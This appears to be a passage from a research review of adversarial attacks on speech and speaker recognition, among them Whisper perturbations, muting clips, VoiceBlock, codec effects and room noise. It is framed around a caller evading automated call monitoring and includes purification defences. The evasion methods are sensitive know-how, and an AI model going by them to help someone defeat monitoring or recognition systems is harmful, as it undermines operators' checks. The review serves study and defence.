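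A targeted attack needs every character to come out right. If a chosen sentence has 20 characters, and each independently has a 90% chance of carrying over to a second recogniser, the whole sentence carries over only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the time. An untargeted attack can do a lot of damage with a much weaker effect. If it changes only 10% of the characters on the second recogniser, again independently, about 41% of five-letter words come out wrong (1 − 0.9⁵).

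*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) suggests that perturbations computed on DeepSpeech were too closely fitted to it. The paper puts more weight on how robust the perturbation is than on how similar the two recognisers are. In support, it cites CommanderSong, an attack that hid commands in music. Adding random noise while computing that attack's perturbation helped it carry over from Kaldi to the recogniser of the Chinese company iFlytek. Xie and colleagues put more weight on the systems, noting that each generation of recognisers has its own way of turning sound into text. Both explanations are plausible, and an attack that succeeds against several networks at once probably has to deal with both problems.

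### Whisper

Whisper tolerates ordinary noise, which suggested that it might also resist deliberate perturbations. Olivier and Raj tested this by using 200 steps of projected gradient descent to raise the loss of the correct transcript. They also ran a targeted attack to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com", which required extra weight on the first token because it was the hardest to change. The table gives the word error rates (WER) for the multilingual models, from smallest to largest.

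| Whisper model | WER, unaltered | WER, random noise as loud as the speech | WER, untargeted attack at 35 decibels | Chosen sentence written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 82.3% |
| Base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 76.5% |
| Small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 64.7% |
| Large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 82.4% |

A perturbation with about one three-thousandth of the power of the speech did more damage than random noise as powerful as the speech. A smaller non-Whisper recogniser, trained only on audiobooks, made about as many errors under attack as Whisper small, so Whisper's much larger training set gave it little extra protection. The results for the targeted attack come from only 17 recordings. In that attack, the large model needed a much louder perturbation than the others, averaging 26.6 decibels below the speech. The targeted attack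 took about 25 minutes per recording on the medium model, compared with two minutes for the untargeted attack.

Recordings in less common languages were easier to garble, which could protect or harm their speakers. The multilingual models first identify the language, and Olivier and Raj attacked only that step. When the medium model misidentified Armenian or Lithuanian, its word error rate (WER) exceeded 100%. A single perturbation that could be added to any recording raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points in all seven languages they tried.

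Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, went for silence. Whisper stops writing when its decoder produces a marker for the end of the text, so they searched for a short clip that would make this marker come first:

maximise Π P(first token = end marker, given the clip followed by recording j), over all training recordings j

The finished clip lasts 0.64 seconds, sounds like static and goes before the unaltered speech. Raina and colleagues computed one for each of eight Whisper models. The clips made Whisper transcribe nothing from 97.8% to 99.7% of audiobook recordings that were not used in the computation. The rate was at least 92% on talks, television and volunteers' recordings. A random clip of noise had no effect. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then Whisper left out at least 40% of the words.

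A phone call is much longer than those test recordings, which averaged about 17 words. Whisper processes long audio in stretches of up to 30 seconds, so a clip at the start of a call would precede only the first stretch. The evader would have to repeat the clip without knowing where the operator's software divides the audio. A blank transcript of a ten-minute conversation may also attract attention. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Shen (2025) turned to suppressing only part of the output, which would look less odd.

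A clip made for one Whisper model did not work on another. The tiny model's clip silenced none of the recordings on the base, small or medium model, and the medium model's clip silenced none on the smaller ones. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end marker having no natural sound. Ordinary words have similar positions relative to one another in each model, since "boy" sounds the same whichever model is used, but the end marker's position varies from model to model. Their measurements fit this explanation for the English-only models. Between the tiny and base versions, the marker's position differed by 12.1 on their scale, against an average of 3.5 for ordinary words. The explanation doesn't fit some multilingual models. Between tiny and medium, the marker differed less than ordinary words did (4.2 against 6.2), but the clip still failed to transfer.

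A single clip computed on four English-only models together silenced the tiny and medium models more than 95% of the time but never silenced the base and small models. An evader would therefore need to know which version the operator runs. Researchers have also tried to steer such models rather than garble their output. *Controlling Whisper* (2024), for example, describes making Whisper translate speech when its operator has set it to transcribe.

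### Newer recognisers

Three studies from 2026 suggest that attacks causing wrong transcripts transfer better than those forcing silence or a chosen sentence. The studies differ in how much the evader has to know about the operator's system.

Many organisations take a public model, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations using only the public version, without querying the privately trained copies, and then tested them on those copies. Across four public models and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), the copies' average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. For a copy of Whisper medium trained further on Polish, WER rose from 9.6% to 86.7%. The perturbations were at least 27 decibels below the speech. This is the most promising of the three results for an evader, provided that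 the operator's software is based on a public model and the evader guesses which one.

Without that knowledge, the evader needs to exploit something that different recognisers share. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a network's representation of the speech sounds rather than the audio samples, then rebuilt the recording with a vocoder, a program that turns such representations into audio. They chose the alterations using Whisper small, which had a WER of 75.4% on the rebuilt recordings. The WER was 53.0% for Whisper large, and 39.8% and 42.1% for HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, two recognisers of a different design. The method limits the change to a tenth of the size of the representation, but this limit is a poor guide to how different the rebuilt speech sounds to a listener.

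Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked the part of a recogniser that converts sound into a representation of its content. Their objective resembles the one for hiding a voice:

minimise Σ cos( fₖ(x + δ), fₖ(x) ), over four feature extractors fₖ

Here each f represents what someone said rather than who said it. The four functions include Whisper's encoder and a speech generator's encoder. A masking limit and a cap on the change to each sample keep the perturbation small. The team ran 500 steps on each recording, which took about 22 seconds of computing per second of audio.

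They tested the result on nine recognisers and report an average WER of 81.9% for English speech from many speakers. That average includes HuBERT (189%) and Whisper (126%), whose features they had used to compute the perturbation. The other seven averaged about 60%, compared with 2.3% for unaltered speech, and ranged from 29.9% for Doubao, a commercial Chinese service, to 103.9% for VibeVoice-ASR, an open model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe reached 49.5%. On Chinese speech, Doubao's WER rose only from 1.1% to 6.3%, so a user could not rely on the attack to work against every service.

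To find out why the attack transfers, Zhang and colleagues looked for a direction of change that the feature extractors share. On 30 recordings, HuBERT's WER was 155% with a perturbation along that direction alone, 192% with the full attack, and 26% with the full attack minus the shared part. This is indirect evidence about unfamiliar systems, because HuBERT was one of the extractors they had attacked, but it fits with the Abdullah team's success in exploiting features that most systems compute.

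Making an attack transfer reduces sound quality. Zhang and colleagues' perturbations were about 16 to 18 decibels below the speech, so they had roughly 50 to 80 times the power of Olivier and Raj's, which were 35 decibels below it. Zhang and colleagues' listeners found the result acceptable, but a recipient would probably notice the perturbations.

Language models that accept speech directly were also vulnerable. Altered recordings raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 3.0% to 97.3% on clear English speech from a single speaker. The average across eleven combinations of model and dataset was 58.3%.

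### What a transcript attack does to the voice

Changing the sounds of speech can also change the speaker embedding. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, measured this with one recording from each of 109 speakers. They used the Carlini and Wagner method to make DeepSpeech output 16 chosen sentences, from "yes" to long sentences with unusual mixtures of sounds. They compared each altered recording with its original using ECAPA-TDNN and a ResNet speaker network, at a threshold that accepted 0.1% of impostor pairs.

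| Sentence the software was to write | Recordings | Still recognised, ECAPA-TDNN | Still recognised, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 109 | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 109 | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| "pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs" | 95 | 86.3% | 94.7% |
| A 19-word sentence about a wizard and a frog | 81 | 44.4% | 71.6% |

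For the 19-word sentence, ECAPA-TDNN failed to recognise more than half of the speakers, even though nobody had tried to hide their voices. The test was easy for the network because it compared each altered clip with the original recording of the same utterance. An operator would normally have a different recording of the speaker, so the recognition rate would probably be lower.

Dar and colleagues attribute part of the effect to phonetics. They found that the perturbations blur vowels towards a neutral sound and swap consonants, and that sounds such as "s", "sh" and "f" were especially unstable. Their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that sentence length and perturbation loudness matter more. Long target sentences need stronger perturbations, and recognition fell as the perturbations grew louder. "Shhh she sees the sea fish", which is full of the unstable sounds,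 left 99.1% of speakers recognisable to ECAPA-TDNN, more than "call emergency services" did. The study didn't compare the attack with random noise of equal loudness, so it can't separate the effect of the attack from that of added noise.

An evader shouldn't rely on this side effect. The study covers only targeted attacks with full access to DeepSpeech, and a person avoiding a keyword search has no reason to force a 19-word sentence into the transcript. The shift is also much smaller than an attack on the speaker embedding itself can produce.

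### How many errors defeat a keyword search?

WER measures errors across the whole transcript, but a search depends on particular words. Suppose a caller says "tell Maria to meet me at the station tonight". If the software transcribes this as "tell Korea to meet me at the station tonight", one word in nine is wrong, a WER of 11%, and a search for "Maria" fails. If it writes "sell Maria two meat tea hat a nation tonight", seven words in nine are wrong, a WER of 78%, and the search succeeds. A transcript with a WER above 100% can still contain the name.

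On average, though, more errors mean more missed keywords, and repetition works against the evader. If the software gets each mention of a word wrong with probability m, independently of the others, and the caller says it n times, the search finds at least one mention with probability

1 − mⁿ

The table uses measured WERs as a rough stand-in for m. The recordings and the loudness of the perturbations differ between rows, so the table shows the scale of the problem but doesn't rank the attacks.

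| Situation | WER | Found if said once | Found if said three times | Found if said five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium, television speech, no attack | 12.3% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Whisper large, attack with full access | 45.3% | 55% | 91% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, transferred attack | 49.5% | 51% | 88% | 97% |
| Private Polish copy of Whisper medium, attack made on the public model | 86.7% | 13% | 35% | 51% |
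| Whisper tiny (English-only), attack with full access | 99.0% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Ordinary transcription errors therefore offer almost no protection to someone who uses a word more than once. An attack that makes half the words wrong would ruin a video's captions, but a search would still usually find a name that comes up three times. For a 90% chance that a search misses all five mentions of a word, the transcription software has to get each mention wrong about 98% of the time, and even a word said only once requires a 90% error rate.

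The independence assumption underestimates the evader's chances, because a successful muting attack removes every mention at once, and a perturbation that makes the recogniser misidentify the language may spoil a whole stretch of speech. Recognisers also tend to do worse on rare names than on common words, so m for an unusual surname may be well above the WER. In other respects the calculation overestimates the evader's chances. It assumes that the operator searches for one exact spelling, but a search could also accept words that sound similar. It also covers only one call, while someone under regular surveillance may make hundreds.

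Operators that use AI to read transcripts for meaning, as LEO Technologies does with prison calls, depend less on any one word. A question-answering test by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much meaning can survive in altered audio. Four speech-capable language models answered questions about 100 audio samples, and another model graded the answers. The average grade fell from 7.58 on the original audio to 5.48 on the altered versions.

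## Evasion in a live call against an unknown system

In the strongest attacks on speaker and speech recognition, the attacker alters a finished recording using a copy of the target network, and the altered file reaches that network intact. A person on a phone call has none of these advantages.

The most obvious constraint in a live call is time. At the speed of Zhang and colleagues' attack on transcripts, protecting a one-minute call would take 22 minutes of computing. A faster computer would solve only part of the problem, because such methods use the whole sentence, and the caller hasn't finished saying it. The software can delay the voice while it works, but only briefly. *VoiceBlock* (O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues, 2022) cites measurements in which a delay of 130 milliseconds still allowed high-quality calls, and an internet connection typically uses up to 25 of those milliseconds.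 At 150 words a minute, an average word lasts 400 milliseconds, so the software has to start altering a word before the caller has finished it.

The caller also can't look inside the operator's system, get feedback from it, or control the line. The phone may suppress noise, and the phone network compresses the sound and loses some of it. A traditional phone line cuts off everything above 4,000 hertz, which removes half the frequency range that most laboratory perturbations can use.

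### Digital input and sound through the air

An evader can add a perturbation digitally or play it through the air. In the digital case, a program or small device changes the audio samples after they leave the microphone and passes the altered sound to the call. O'Reilly and colleagues call this an "over-the-line" attack. The perturbation enters the call exactly as the evader computed it, and the program can delay the voice by the few milliseconds it needs. But the evader must control the equipment, so this is possible on a video call from their own laptop but not on a prison wall telephone.

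An over-the-air attack needs no access to the phone. A loudspeaker near the caller plays the perturbation, and the microphone picks it up along with the voice. However, the voice goes straight into the microphone, so software cannot delay it. The perturbation is also hard to align with the voice. Sound travels about 34 centimetres in a millisecond, so moving the loudspeaker by 10 centimetres shifts the perturbation by about 0.3 milliseconds. At 1,600 hertz, that is nearly half a cycle, enough to put peaks almost where the troughs were. Echoes from the walls add further copies with other delays. The perturbation usually has to be louder to work under these conditions.

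### Removing the faint parts of speech

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed an attack for a dissident on a monitored phone line. It disrupts machine recognition while keeping the speech clear to people, the opposite of the noise-like hidden commands in earlier work led by Hadi Abdullah. The title comes from one result, in which a recogniser transcribed the altered words "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

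The team suspected that recognisers depend on faint components of speech that people don't need. The attack therefore splits a stretch of speech into components, deletes those weaker than a threshold, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. One version uses a Fourier transform, so the components are frequencies. For the earlier samples 1, 2, 3, 4, the frequency strengths are 10, 2.83, 2 and 2.83. With a threshold of 2.5, the attack deletes the third component and rebuilds the samples from the other three as 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5. The new samples keep 97% of the original energy and the overall rise, but lose some detail. The other version uses singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which derives the components from the recording instead of using fixed frequencies.

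If the threshold is too low, the software still transcribes the speech correctly, and if it is too high, people can't understand the speech either. The attack searches for the lowest threshold that works by sending altered audio to a recogniser, lowering the threshold after a wrong transcript and raising it after a correct one. Each test halves the remaining range, so the team's limit of 15 tests is enough to choose among 32,768 settings. FakeBob, by comparison, needed thousands of submissions.

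The team also tried altering a single speech sound, about 31 milliseconds long on average, in a sentence. This could spoil several words, because many recognisers use earlier words to predict later ones. One such change made Google's standard recogniser transcribe "the emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple". The team estimated that one altered sound in a ten-word sentence would make Facebook's Wit recogniser get about seven words wrong, but Google's only about two. Vowels were the easiest sounds to exploit.

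A caller can't test thresholds on the operator's recogniser, so audio altered to evade one recogniser has to work on another. Abdullah and colleagues used singular spectrum analysis (SSA) to make altered versions of 1,000 common English words for each of five recognisers, then estimated how often each set would also cause errors in the other four.

| Recogniser used to make the audio | Google, phone model | Google, standard model | Wit | Sphinx | DeepSpeech 1 |
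|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, phone model | – | 78% | 83% | 42% | 87% |
| Google, standard model | 13% | – | 65% | 22% | 70% |
| Wit | 6% | 10% | – | 14% | 52% |
| Sphinx | 21% | 74% | 81% | – | 80% |
| DeepSpeech 1 | 3% | 7% | 31% | 12% | – |

Google's phone model, trained on call audio, was the hardest to fool. Audio made to fool it had lost the most detail and had an estimated success rate of at least 42% on the other models, compared with 3% to 31% for audio made for DeepSpeech, the easiest to fool. An evader is therefore better off preparing against the toughest recogniser they can access.

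These percentages are rough estimates. The team measured how far each altered word differed from the original, but didn't play one recogniser's audio to another. It counted a word as transferable if this distortion was at least the average that the second recogniser had required. Suppose that fooling Sphinx took an average distortion of 0.010, and that 420 of the 1,000 words made for Google's phone model had at least that much. The estimate would then be 42%. It may be too high, because it ignores which components of the audio the attack removed. It may also be too low, because all the audio made for a recogniser fools that recogniser, but the formula would count only the words with at least average distortion. The order of the recognisers is more reliable than the percentages. All five recognisers date from 2019 or earlier, before Whisper.

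To test the effect of the phone channel, Abdullah and colleagues took attack audio that had already worked, sent it through AT&T's mobile network to an iPhone, and gave the received sound to the same recognisers. The Fourier version survived better than the SSA version, and consistently failed only against DeepSpeech and Wit. This is stronger evidence than the transfer table because the audio travelled over a real network. But the team had prepared the recordings in advance and tuned them to those recognisers, which a live caller can't do against an unknown system.

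To check that people could still follow the speech, Abdullah and colleagues had an automated system phone 61 volunteers and play a one-minute conversation with some altered parts. The volunteers typed what they heard. Their average accuracy was 98% on the unaltered speech and 90% on the altered speech, so about one listener made a mistake on the unaltered speech and about six on the altered speech. If the alteration made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 2.4% of the time. The team had set its significance threshold at 1%, so it concluded that the attack doesn't hinder understanding. By the more common threshold of 5%, the difference is significant, and the attack probably does make speech a little harder to follow.

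Hiding the speaker's identity was harder. The team trained Microsoft's Azure service to identify 20 people, then altered one sound in each test sentence. SSA succeeded more often than the Fourier version, but it needed relatively heavy distortion for most kinds of sound. The team estimated that an evader would have to alter about one sound in every eight words to be fairly sure of success. They expected the attack to work over a mobile network too, but they tested only transcripts there, and SSA held up less well than the Fourier version.

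### A filter that changes with the voice

The original attack can't run during a conversation because it needs the whole word to search for the best threshold. O'Reilly and colleagues made a live version that deletes faint frequencies in every frame at a fixed threshold. It hid speakers very well, but the altered speech scored only 0.63 on STOI, a measure of intelligibility, compared with 0.99 for unaltered speech. They designed their own system, VoiceBlock, to hide the speaker with much less damage to the speech.

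VoiceBlock is a neural network that controls a filter, like an equaliser whose sliders move many times a second. It cuts the speech into 16-millisecond frames, starting a new one every 8 milliseconds. For each frame, the network chooses a multiplier for each frequency band. It bases these on the pitch, the loudness, the spectrogram, an estimate of which speech sound the caller is making, and an embedding of the caller's voice computed in advance from less than a minute of speech.

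A multiplier of 1 leaves a band unchanged, and a cap limits how far the multipliers can differ from 1. With a cap of 0.5, a band with a strength of 0.2 would end up between 0.1 and 0.3. A silent band stays silent whatever the multiplier, so the filter adds no hiss to pauses, whereas an added perturbation can.

VoiceBlock's network looks five frames ahead, which gives a theoretical delay of 56 milliseconds. With 25 more for the connection, the total is 81 milliseconds, well below the 130 that callers accept. Computing adds a little to this, as VoiceBlock took 8 to 10 milliseconds to process each 40-millisecond chunk of sound on two ordinary processors.

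For training, O'Reilly and colleagues had to decide how far to move a voice. They measured the distance between two embeddings as 1 minus their cosine. They then computed the distances between individual recordings and the average embeddings of 40 speakers, and took as their threshold the value that a quarter of these distances fall below. The network's penalty for each recording was

penalty = threshold − distance + margin, or zero if this is negative

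Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the margin 0.05. An unaltered recording at a distance of 0.30 from the caller's enrolled voice has a penalty of 0.55. If the filter moves it to 0.70, the penalty falls to 0.15, and at 0.85 it reaches zero. Moving the voice further doesn't reduce this penalty, and a separate penalty for changes to the sound discourages it.

In a search of a database of 1,251 speakers, a recording exactly at the threshold would match about 310 other speakers better than it matched the caller's own enrolled voice. An investigator who checked only the best matches would therefore miss the caller.

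To test this, the team enrolled all 1,251 celebrities in VoxCeleb1 and searched for each test recording among them. The familiar system was ResNetSE34v2, the network used in training. The unfamiliar one was Y-Vector, which reads the raw audio samples instead of a spectrogram. The table shows how often the search ranked the right speaker first (top-1 accuracy) and how often it ranked them in the top ten.

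| Alteration | Sound quality (PESQ) | Familiar network, first | Familiar network, top ten | Unfamiliar network, first | Unfamiliar network, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 | 99% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| VoiceBlock | 3.74 | 3% | 10% | 35% | 66% |
| One perturbation, repeated throughout | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 48% | 73% |
| Faint frequencies removed in every frame | 1.11 | 2% | 12% | 3% | 13% |
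| White noise, ten times as powerful as the speech | 1.03 | 16% | 47% | 0% | 1% |

On the familiar network, VoiceBlock nearly eliminated correct identifications while keeping the sound good. On the unfamiliar network, the search still ranked the right person first for about a third of the recordings and in the top ten for two thirds. The operator of a prison system could check those ten names against phone numbers and dates, and would often find the caller. The cruder methods worked on at least the unfamiliar network, but few people would want to hold a conversation through them.

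Even the unfamiliar network may have been a fairly easy case. It differs from the familiar one in its design and in how it processes sound, but both learned from the same collection of YouTube speech. An operator's network may have learned from other recordings as well, including phone calls, which could weaken the transfer further. Both networks also received the audio as clean files, with twice as many samples per second as a traditional phone line carries. O'Reilly and colleagues left real communication channels to future work.

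A longer call probably also makes the caller easier to identify. The test recordings lasted four seconds each, so five minutes of speech contains 75 stretches of that length. At 35% accuracy, the unfamiliar network would identify the caller correctly in about 26 of them. If its errors were spread over many names, the caller's name would stand out. This calculation assumes that every voice is about equally easy to hide, but VoiceBlock may hide some people almost always and others almost never.

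The evidence on sound quality comes from only seven listeners. The team recruited 20 people online to rate the altered recordings from 0 to 100, but excluded four who failed a hearing check and nine who rated white noise above clean speech. In 140 comparisons, the remaining listeners preferred VoiceBlock to the other alterations and rated it close to the original. Its difference from the original was significant in one statistical test (p = 0.024) but not in another (p = 0.071). With so few listeners, it is hard to conclude more than that VoiceBlock sounds much better than the alternatives in the table.

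Computing speed, at least, is becoming less of an obstacle. Deng, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *V-Cloak*, trained a network that alters a recording in a single pass while keeping the voice recognisable to people. Processing takes about 1.1% of the recording's length. They trained the network against ECAPA-TDNN and report that it also worked on other speaker verification systems, including a commercial one. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, produce perturbations in under 7 milliseconds, with success rates of up to 99% at making a system give a chosen wrong answer.

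Neither figure is the delay a caller would notice, because a network that needs a whole second of speech before it can start delays the conversation by a second, however fast it then runs. Some recent systems for live speech, such as *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), replace the voice instead of perturbing it. *DarkStream* (2025) also does this, with a delay of a few hundred milliseconds on ordinary processors, several times VoiceBlock's.

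### What the line does to a perturbation

Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second takes 256,000 bits a second. A codec compresses sound for sending and rebuilds it at the other end. It uses far fewer bits by discarding detail that people hardly notice, such as a faint perturbation.

Mathov, Ben Senior and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on internet calls in *Stop Bugging Me! Evading Modern-Day Wiretapping Using Adversarial Perturbations*. They imagined an eavesdropper who transcribes calls automatically, uses software to detect their topics, and has a person listen only to the interesting calls. As a defence, they computed a three-second perturbation that the caller repeats throughout the conversation. They assumed the caller knew the eavesdropper's recogniser, DeepSpeech. A small external microphone with its own processor added the perturbation before the sound reached the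 computer, so spyware there would never receive the clean voice.

Mathov and colleagues played recorded debate speeches into this microphone and sent them over Skype. On the caller's computer, before Skype had processed the sound, the eavesdropper's ten most likely topics included only 10% of those from the clean recording. At the other end of the call, the share was 20%. Two kinds of random noise with the same maximum strength left 32% and 42%. With Zoom, Slack and Google Meet, the perturbation left 18% to 23%. The call thus weakened the perturbation, but it still worked better than random noise. The perturbation was noticeable, with about 2% of the power of the speech, but the researchers reasoned that a listener who wants privacy will put up with some noise.

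A single correct topic can be enough to reveal what a conversation is about, so the team also counted the recordings in which the eavesdropper found at least one. With an alert system that ignored topics below 95% confidence, this happened for an average of 5.7% of each speaker's recordings on the caller's side and 18.5% on the other side. Results varied widely between speakers. On the other side, the eavesdropper found no topics in any of the 17 recordings by three of the speakers, but found topics in five of another speaker's eight recordings. Longer recordings also tended to reveal more. Someone whose voice suits the perturbation could be well protected but would have no way of knowing it.

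Recent codecs can remove more of a perturbation. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) attacked two recognisers, Whisper's base model and wav2vec 2.0, using projected gradient descent and changing each sample by at most 0.001. They then compressed the altered recordings with two conventional codecs (MP3 and Opus) and three neural ones (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi), which use a trained network to turn sound into a short code and rebuild the sound from it. On unaltered, uncompressed speech, the recognisers' word error rates were 5.3% and 3.9% respectively.

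| Compression after the attack | Bits per second | WER, Whisper base | WER, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 8,000 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 4,500 | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 4,500 | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 4,500 | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 4,400 | 8.9% | 5.2% |

Opus, which many internet calls use, halved Whisper's errors. MP3 and Opus made wav2vec 2.0's transcripts worse, so some of Whisper's remaining errors probably come from the heavy compression rather than the attack. Ordinary calls use higher bitrates, which would probably leave more of the perturbation in place. The neural codecs brought both recognisers close to their normal accuracy. If call services adopt such codecs, a perturbation like this one could stop protecting the caller almost entirely without the operator doing anything.

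The caller can respond by including the codec in the computation. When Prescott and colleagues did so, the settings that had protected Whisper best largely lost their advantage. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes a more direct method, which changes the codec's compressed representation of the sound instead of the samples. The codec discards small changes to the samples but preserves this representation, so the alteration survives. The attacks targeted language models that accept speech, and an evader using this method would have to know or guess which codec the call uses.

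The experiments on internet calls, codecs and AT&T's network all measured transcripts. They offer little guidance to someone who wants to hide their voice, because a speaker recognition network may rely on different details of the sound, and compression may remove more or less of a perturbation aimed at that network than of one aimed at transcription.

### Noise played into the room

A loudspeaker in the room can only disturb words that the speaker hasn't said yet. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, therefore trained a network to forecast the noise. It takes the last two seconds of speech and produces half a second of noise, which the loudspeaker plays half a second later. The network learns to produce noise that will disrupt recognition whichever likely words come next, without predicting the words themselves. Computing the noise takes 14 milliseconds,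 and the rest of the half-second allows for recording and playback. The first two and a half seconds of any conversation are unprotected.

The maximum strength of the noise was 0.8% of the loudest point in the speech, about as noticeable as a quiet air conditioner. It raised the word error rate of DeepSpeech, the recogniser used in training, from 11.3% to 80.2%, while random noise of the same strength raised it to 12.8%. When the team swapped the noise between recordings, the error rate fell to 35.0%, which means that much of the effect came from matching the noise to what the speaker had just said. People who transcribed the speech made only 4% more errors with the noise than without it.

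On wav2vec 2.0, which was not used in training, the error rate rose from 3.8% to 28.0%. That is well above the 3.9% for random noise but too low to defeat a keyword search, which would still have a 72% chance of finding a word the speaker says once and a 98% chance if they say it three times.

On DeepSpeech, the most common words, such as "the" and "our", were also the hardest to disrupt, and longer words were usually easier. The attack left the software hardly able to recognise "remembered" but did not affect "held" or "often". This favours the speaker, because a search is more likely to be for a long or unusual word than for "the".

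All these error rates come from recordings to which the team added the noise by computer. They also played the noise in two real places while a person spoke, but they give only a few sample transcripts from those trials. On a phone call, the other person would hear the noise too, and a phone that suppresses background sound might remove some of it. The method seems better suited to a conversation in a room where someone else's device may be listening.

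In another room experiment, *SafeSpeech* played its perturbation live while a phone half a metre away recorded the speaker. Sending the sound to the loudspeaker took 0.37 seconds. This shows that live playback is feasible, but it is little evidence about recognition because the perturbation targets cloning.

*Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection via Acoustic Adversarial Evasion* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents DARE-GP, a system that hides a speaker's emotion from a smart speaker while leaving the spoken command intact. It uses a fixed set of tones, which avoids both the forecasting and the alignment problem. Emotion detection also matters to callers, because LEO Technologies advertises software that gauges distress in prison calls.

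DARE-GP uses an evolutionary algorithm to find the tones. It starts with many combinations of tones, each tone with its own frequency, starting time, length and loudness. It scores every combination by how often it causes an emotion classifier to err without spoiling the transcript. It keeps the best, mixes and alters them, and repeats this over many generations. The final combination works on sentences not used in the search, so the device has nothing to compute while the person talks.

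The researchers tested the tones on seven emotion classifiers that they had not used in the search. They counted a success only if the classifier was right without the tones and wrong with them, and the transcript stayed correct. The success rate was between 67% and 85% on six classifiers but only 30% on the seventh, which used wav2vec. An evader who can't find out which classifier the operator runs has to allow for a success rate as low as 30%.

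For a realistic test, the team put a small loudspeaker against an Amazon Echo or Echo Dot and played recorded speech from various distances. When the speech came from about 30 centimetres away, the tones hid the emotion from the researchers' classifiers about 81% of the time on both devices. At nearly three metres, they hid it 71% of the time on the Echo Dot. Alexa's transcripts had a word error rate below 2%. The loudest tones measured 50 decibels in a room with 46 decibels of background noise. The method is probably this robust largely because the loudspeaker touches the device. The tones travel through the casing as well as the air, and the distance between the loudspeaker and the device never changes.

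In an automatic version, a cheap Raspberry Pi computer listened for the word "Alexa" and started the tones an average of 0.15 seconds later. The tones succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 76% without the delay. The experiment used publicly available emotion classifiers, not Amazon's, so it can't show whether the tones would fool software that Amazon might use.

Tone combinations made for one group of speakers failed on another, so a household would first need recordings of its members labelled by emotion. The method also relies on placing a loudspeaker against the listening device. A caller could hold one against their own phone, but the person at the other end would hear the tones, and the phone network might filter them out before they reached the operator.

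## Whether the alteration can be removed or trained away

A phone line weakens a perturbation incidentally. An operator can weaken or remove one deliberately by processing every incoming recording before the recogniser receives it, which is called purification. The operator can also try to detect altered recordings, or retrain the recogniser on examples of them. Each option somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary speech, which makes up nearly all of what an operator handles.

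### Cleaning the audio

The simplest methods disturb a recording slightly, on the assumption that a perturbation depends on exact sample values and a voice doesn't. The operator can add faint noise, round the samples, smooth them, filter out high frequencies, or compress and decompress the audio.

Suppose a perturbation raises every audio sample by 65, and the software then rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of 256. A sample of 1,000 becomes 1,065, and both round to 1,024, so the change disappears. A sample of 1,130 becomes 1,195, and these round to 1,024 and 1,280, so the change grows to 256. About one sample in four changes by 256 in this way, so the perturbation remains in scattered samples and the average change is still about 65.

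Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, tested 22 ways of cleaning audio on an i-vector system that identifies speakers from ten enrolled people. The attack succeeded if the system gave any wrong name. Ten steps of projected gradient descent cut the system's accuracy from 99.8% to zero. Adding noise restored it to 77.8% and rounding to 61.2%, but filtering out high frequencies did not help. Adding noise also cut accuracy on unaltered recordings to 89.2%. Newer networks probably lose less accuracy from added noise, because engineers train them on noisy recordings.

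None of the 22 cleaning methods worked well against the Kenansville attack, which deletes faint parts of speech. Accuracy was 8.0% without cleaning and at most 41.8% with it. Cleaning can't easily restore deleted speech, although it can disrupt sounds that an evader has added. But the Kenansville recordings in this test were heavily distorted, so a listener would have noticed the attack.

More elaborate cleaners rebuild the speech. A denoiser is a network that learns from pairs of noisy and clean recordings. A diffusion model learns to remove noise in small steps, so the operator first adds noise to swamp the perturbation and then has the model take the noise out. The first half of the process is

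xₜ = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · noise

where x is the incoming recording and ᾱ is slightly below 1 for light cleaning. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, tested the two halves separately on ECAPA-TDNN. Impersonation attacks had raised its equal error rate (EER) from 1.25% to 69.35%. The full process brought the EER down to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it brought it down to 4.05% in less than a tenth of the time. The noise did nearly all the work.

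They then trained a network to choose noise that disturbs the speaker embedding as little as possible. The EER on ordinary speech was 1.75% with this method and 2.95% with plain random noise. Processing took 1.4% of the recording's length, fast enough for live calls.

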